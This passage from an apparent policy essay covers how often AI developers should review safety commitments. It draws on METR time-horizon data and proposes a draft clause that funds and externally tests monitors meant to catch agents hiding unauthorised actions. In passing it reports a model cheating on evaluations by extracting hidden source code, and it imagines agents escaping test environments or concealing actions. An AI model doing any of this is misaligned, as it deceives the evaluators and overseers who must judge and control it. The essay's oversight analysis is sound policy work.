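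Huang also writes that adaptive management has few documented successes, and blames one-year budgets and agencies that discourage experiments. Managers who apply adaptive management badly can use it as an excuse to delay. An AI developer could do the same by announcing a study of a danger when it already has enough evidence to act.

Even a well-designed experiment may have the wrong objective. Florida's wildlife managers once tried to stop the number of alligators from falling. When the number grew and residents complained, the managers changed their objective to keeping the population within 25 per cent of its 1980s level. Williams and Brown therefore recommend reconsidering objectives, options and monitoring methods from time to time, separately from the regular cycle of measuring and adjusting.

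### How long the interval should be

For AI, the most widely cited measure of the pace of change is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. If this length doubles every *d* months, it grows over *t* months by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}.$$

The original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For models released since 2023, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days with the tasks it adopted in January and 165 days with its older tasks.

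| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 131 days | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 48 |
| 165 days | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 21 |

If a developer reviews a rule every two years, agents could therefore be able to do tasks 20 to 60 times longer at one review than at the last. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) found even a yearly review of the evidence too slow, and added updates between editions of the International AI Safety Report.

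Researchers know the rate of growth better than the horizon of any particular model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's many attempts to cheat.

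A longer task isn't proportionally more dangerous either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure of capability has units of equal size. Progress may also be uneven across subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added tasks requiring judgement. In one of these tasks, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

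Inside companies, the horizons seem to be much shorter. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A simple S-shaped curve fitted to these figures suggests that agents succeeded half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. But the task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time would have risen only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates extrapolate a long way from two data points for each month, but they suggest that both sides could be right. A developer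 worried about rare successes, such as one agent in ten breaking out of a test environment, needs shorter review intervals than one waiting for agents reliable enough to replace staff.

The cost of reviewing sets a limit in the other direction. Bennear and Wiener found that laws rarely explain why they chose a particular interval, and argue that it should shorten as change speeds up and lengthen as reviews become more costly. Suppose each review costs *r*, and an ageing rule does harm at a monthly rate that starts at zero after a review and rises by *c* each month. Reviewing every *T* months then costs an average of

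$$\frac{r}{T}+\frac{cT}{2}$$

a month, which is lowest when *T* is √(2*r*/*c*). With *r* at 18 and *c* at 1, the best interval is six months. If conditions changed four times as fast, it would be three months. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a review that thorough could barely finish before the next one began if they came every three months. Six months is a reasonable starting point.

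### Why a date needs a trigger

A lot can still change between six-monthly reviews. Zvi points out that METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic rose from at least 1.5 times to about 1.9 times within about six weeks. If a jump in capability comes at a random moment between reviews, the next review is three months away on average. A trigger that immediately catches 60 per cent of such jumps cuts the average wait to 1.2 months.

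But a trigger can't replace the date, because the measurement it depends on may never be made. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model long after its release or not at all. A trigger can also fire when the model hasn't changed. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which would have set off a trigger placed 30 per cent above the old figure.

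Some review triggers don't require measuring capabilities. The US aviation regulator treats repeated requests for the same exemption, common with drones, as a sign that the rule is out of date. A developer could count how often its staff ask for exceptions to a safety rule. Whatever the trigger, the review date should be explicit. Bennear and Wiener found that agencies complied more regularly with laws requiring a review every set number of years than with laws requiring one "periodically", the word xAI now uses for its framework.

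### The specimen clause

In the following draft clause, a developer promises to use part of its computing power for six months to work on the problem of agents that hide what they are doing. The shares are illustrative.

1. From 1 January to 30 June 2027, the company will use 5 per cent of the compute it spends each month on training and experiments to build monitors that catch its AI agents hiding unauthorised actions. Running existing monitors does not count. The 5 per cent is a placeholder.
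2. By the tenth day of each month, the company will publish the share it used in the previous month.
3. An outside assessor will write 300 test cases in which an agent tries to hide an unauthorised action, and will keep them from the staff who build the monitor. The company will supply its most capable internal model to act as the agent. During the test the monitor may flag no more than 1 per cent of harmless work.
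4. The company will pay the assessor in full by 1 January and give it access from that day. The assessor will publish its result by 15 June. The company may remove details that would help an attacker or a competitor, and the assessor may state what kind of detail is missing and whether its conclusions depend on it.
5. If the monitor misses 8 cases or fewer, the share falls to 2 per cent on 1 July. If it misses 23 or more, the share rises to 8 per cent, and a person must approve every agent's access to outside systems until a monitor passes. If it misses 9 to 22, the 5 per cent continues for three months and the assessor runs one more test with 600 new cases. If the monitor then misses more than 20, the company must treat it as having failed.
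6. If the company prevents the assessor from publishing a result by 30 June, the share rises to 8 per cent until there is one. If the assessor is late for any other reason, the 5 per cent continues.
7. The board will meet within 30 days if a monitor misses a real unauthorised action, if agents' success rate on a fixed set of long tasks doubles, or if a competitor releases a clearly more capable model. The board may bring the test forward or raise the share. It may also postpone one month's compute, which the company must make up by 30 June and before any weakening takes effect.
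8. The company may strengthen these terms at once. To weaken or withdraw them, it must publish the new wording, its reasons and the assessor's comments 60 days beforehand. Any share set under paragraph 5 or 6 lasts six months at most, and the company will review it on the same terms.

The first two paragraphs specify which compute counts and apply the share month by month, which avoids the ambiguities in OpenAI's 2023 pledge. Reporting the share should be practical, since OpenAI already tracks how much of its researchers' time goes to safety and alignment. That figure rose by 77 per cent from January to September 2026.

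The pass marks in paragraph 5 are set for a company that wants a monitor to miss no more than 5 per cent of attempts. A monitor that misses exactly 5 per cent would average 15 misses in 300. By chance, it would miss 8 or fewer less than 4 per cent of the time, and 23 or more about 3 per cent of the time. The company therefore has to do clearly better than the standard to get its compute back, and an assessor who finds that the monitor has failed has strong grounds for saying so. Because both thresholds are strict, many results will be inconclusive. A monitor with a true miss rate of 3 per cent has only about a 45 per cent chance of passing the first test. With 600 cases and a pass mark of 20 misses, its chance is about 73 per cent.

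Paragraph 6 gives the company's management a reason not to stall, since management presumably wants the compute for other work. The safety team has the opposite incentive, since its share rises if the monitor fails. This is one reason that an outsider should run the test and that failure also restricts the agents the rest of the company relies on. Even so, the company should check whether the team is really trying to make the monitor work.

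At the IRGC conference, the policy scholar Granger Morgan suggested asking "red teams" to find ways of gaming a rule before it takes effect. If paragraph 7 had required only that the company make up postponed compute by 30 June, a red team would have found a loophole. The company could have postponed April's share, given notice of withdrawal, and left before making it up. The paragraph therefore requires the company to make up the compute before any weakening takes effect.

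### The clause in three situations

If the company uses 1,000 units of compute a month, the monitoring project receives 50 a month, for a total of 300 by the end of June.

The clause is simple to apply if the evidence arrives. Suppose the monitor misses 6 of the 300 hidden actions. The share falls to 20 units a month from July, and the company has a monitor that an outsider has tested. But the result applies only to the company's agents as of May. If task length keeps doubling every four months, agents could be working on tasks nearly three times as long by November, which may give them more places to hide something. The company therefore has to repeat the test by the end of the year, with new cases and its newest model.

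Now suppose the monitor misses 14 of 300 cases, or 4.7 per cent. That is within the standard, as management may argue, but a monitor that really misses 7 per cent would do at least that well about one time in 15, so the result leaves considerable doubt. The project keeps its 50 units a month until the end of September while the assessor runs the larger test. The company therefore gives the project 90 units more than it would have after a pass. If the second test doesn't produce a pass, the share rises, so the company, unlike Congress, can't keep extending on the same terms.

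In the third situation, which is harder, a rival releases a much better model in March and the company's product teams want all the computing power they can get. The board has to meet within 30 days. The board can postpone April's 50 units, in which case the project gets 75 a month in May and June instead of 50. It can also bring the test forward if the company is about to release a stronger model of its own. The clause doesn't stop the company from releasing that model, which makes the promise easier for one company to keep on its own but limits the protection it gives.

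If the company gave notice of withdrawal on 15 March, it could leave on 14 May, after providing about three-quarters of the promised compute but before the assessor published a result. Employees and customers would have two months to object, but nobody could force the company to stay. The company could make leaving harder by contracting to give the assessor the remaining compute if it withdraws. A promise to withhold a valuable model until the monitor passed would need much stronger backing, for the reasons that ended Anthropic's pledge to pause.

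### The objection that each review invites weakening

Reviewing a promise every six months gives its opponents two scheduled chances a year to attack it, whereas a permanent promise gives them none. If a fifth of reviews weaken the promise and none strengthen it, the original terms have only about a one in three chance of surviving five reviews, or two and a half years. The archive of Anthropic's goals shows how this can happen through small changes, such as a postponed deadline or a loosened definition, each made for a plausible reason.

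But promises without a review date have fared no better. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI dissolved the team that was supposed to use its promised compute. Companies have the opposite fear about reviews. The political scientist Kenneth Oye told the IRGC conference that firms fear adaptive rules will only get stricter. Both fears are easier to answer if a result determines whether the promise becomes stricter or looser. The specimen clause reduces the compute commitment if the monitor performs well and increases it if the monitor performs badly.

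The objection is strongest when the board decides every six months whether to keep the promise. A company can limit this problem by following Williams and Brown's advice to separate the two kinds of review. Every six months, it would only apply the test result. Once a year, with notice, it would reconsider whether hidden actions were still the right problem and 5 per cent the right standard. The company could still abuse the yearly review, but people who want to hold it to its promise would have one occasion to watch instead of several.

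### The objection that firm dates reward hurried work

People can meet a deadline without doing the work properly. xAI met the Seoul deadline with a framework full of placeholders, and Anthropic found that testing every three months crowded out thorough tests. EPA staff told Bennear and Wiener that some of the agency's statutory timetables were too demanding for its resources. Some officials at other agencies described the reviews that a small-business law requires every ten years as little more than box-ticking.

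Haste is particularly risky when testing AI, because a careless evaluator can mistake cheating for skill. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and an evaluator rushing to meet a deadline might have recorded a success.

The specimen clause gives the assessor access nearly six months before its report is due, an idea borrowed from the EPA's practice of keeping specialists on a subject between reviews. The assessor is paid before it reports and can report an inconclusive result, so it gains little by forcing a verdict. The staff building the monitor may still rush, or design it to catch only the tricks they expect in the test. Keeping the test cases secret and writing new ones each time reduces the second problem but doesn't eliminate it.

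Hurrying the assessor somewhat may be worth it, since OpenAI's four-year pledge had no interim dates and led to no public account of the compute used. If the assessor needs longer, the clause allows it, and the company keeps spending 5 per cent in the meantime. For a company whose monitor would have passed, each month of delay uses up 30 of its 1,000 units.
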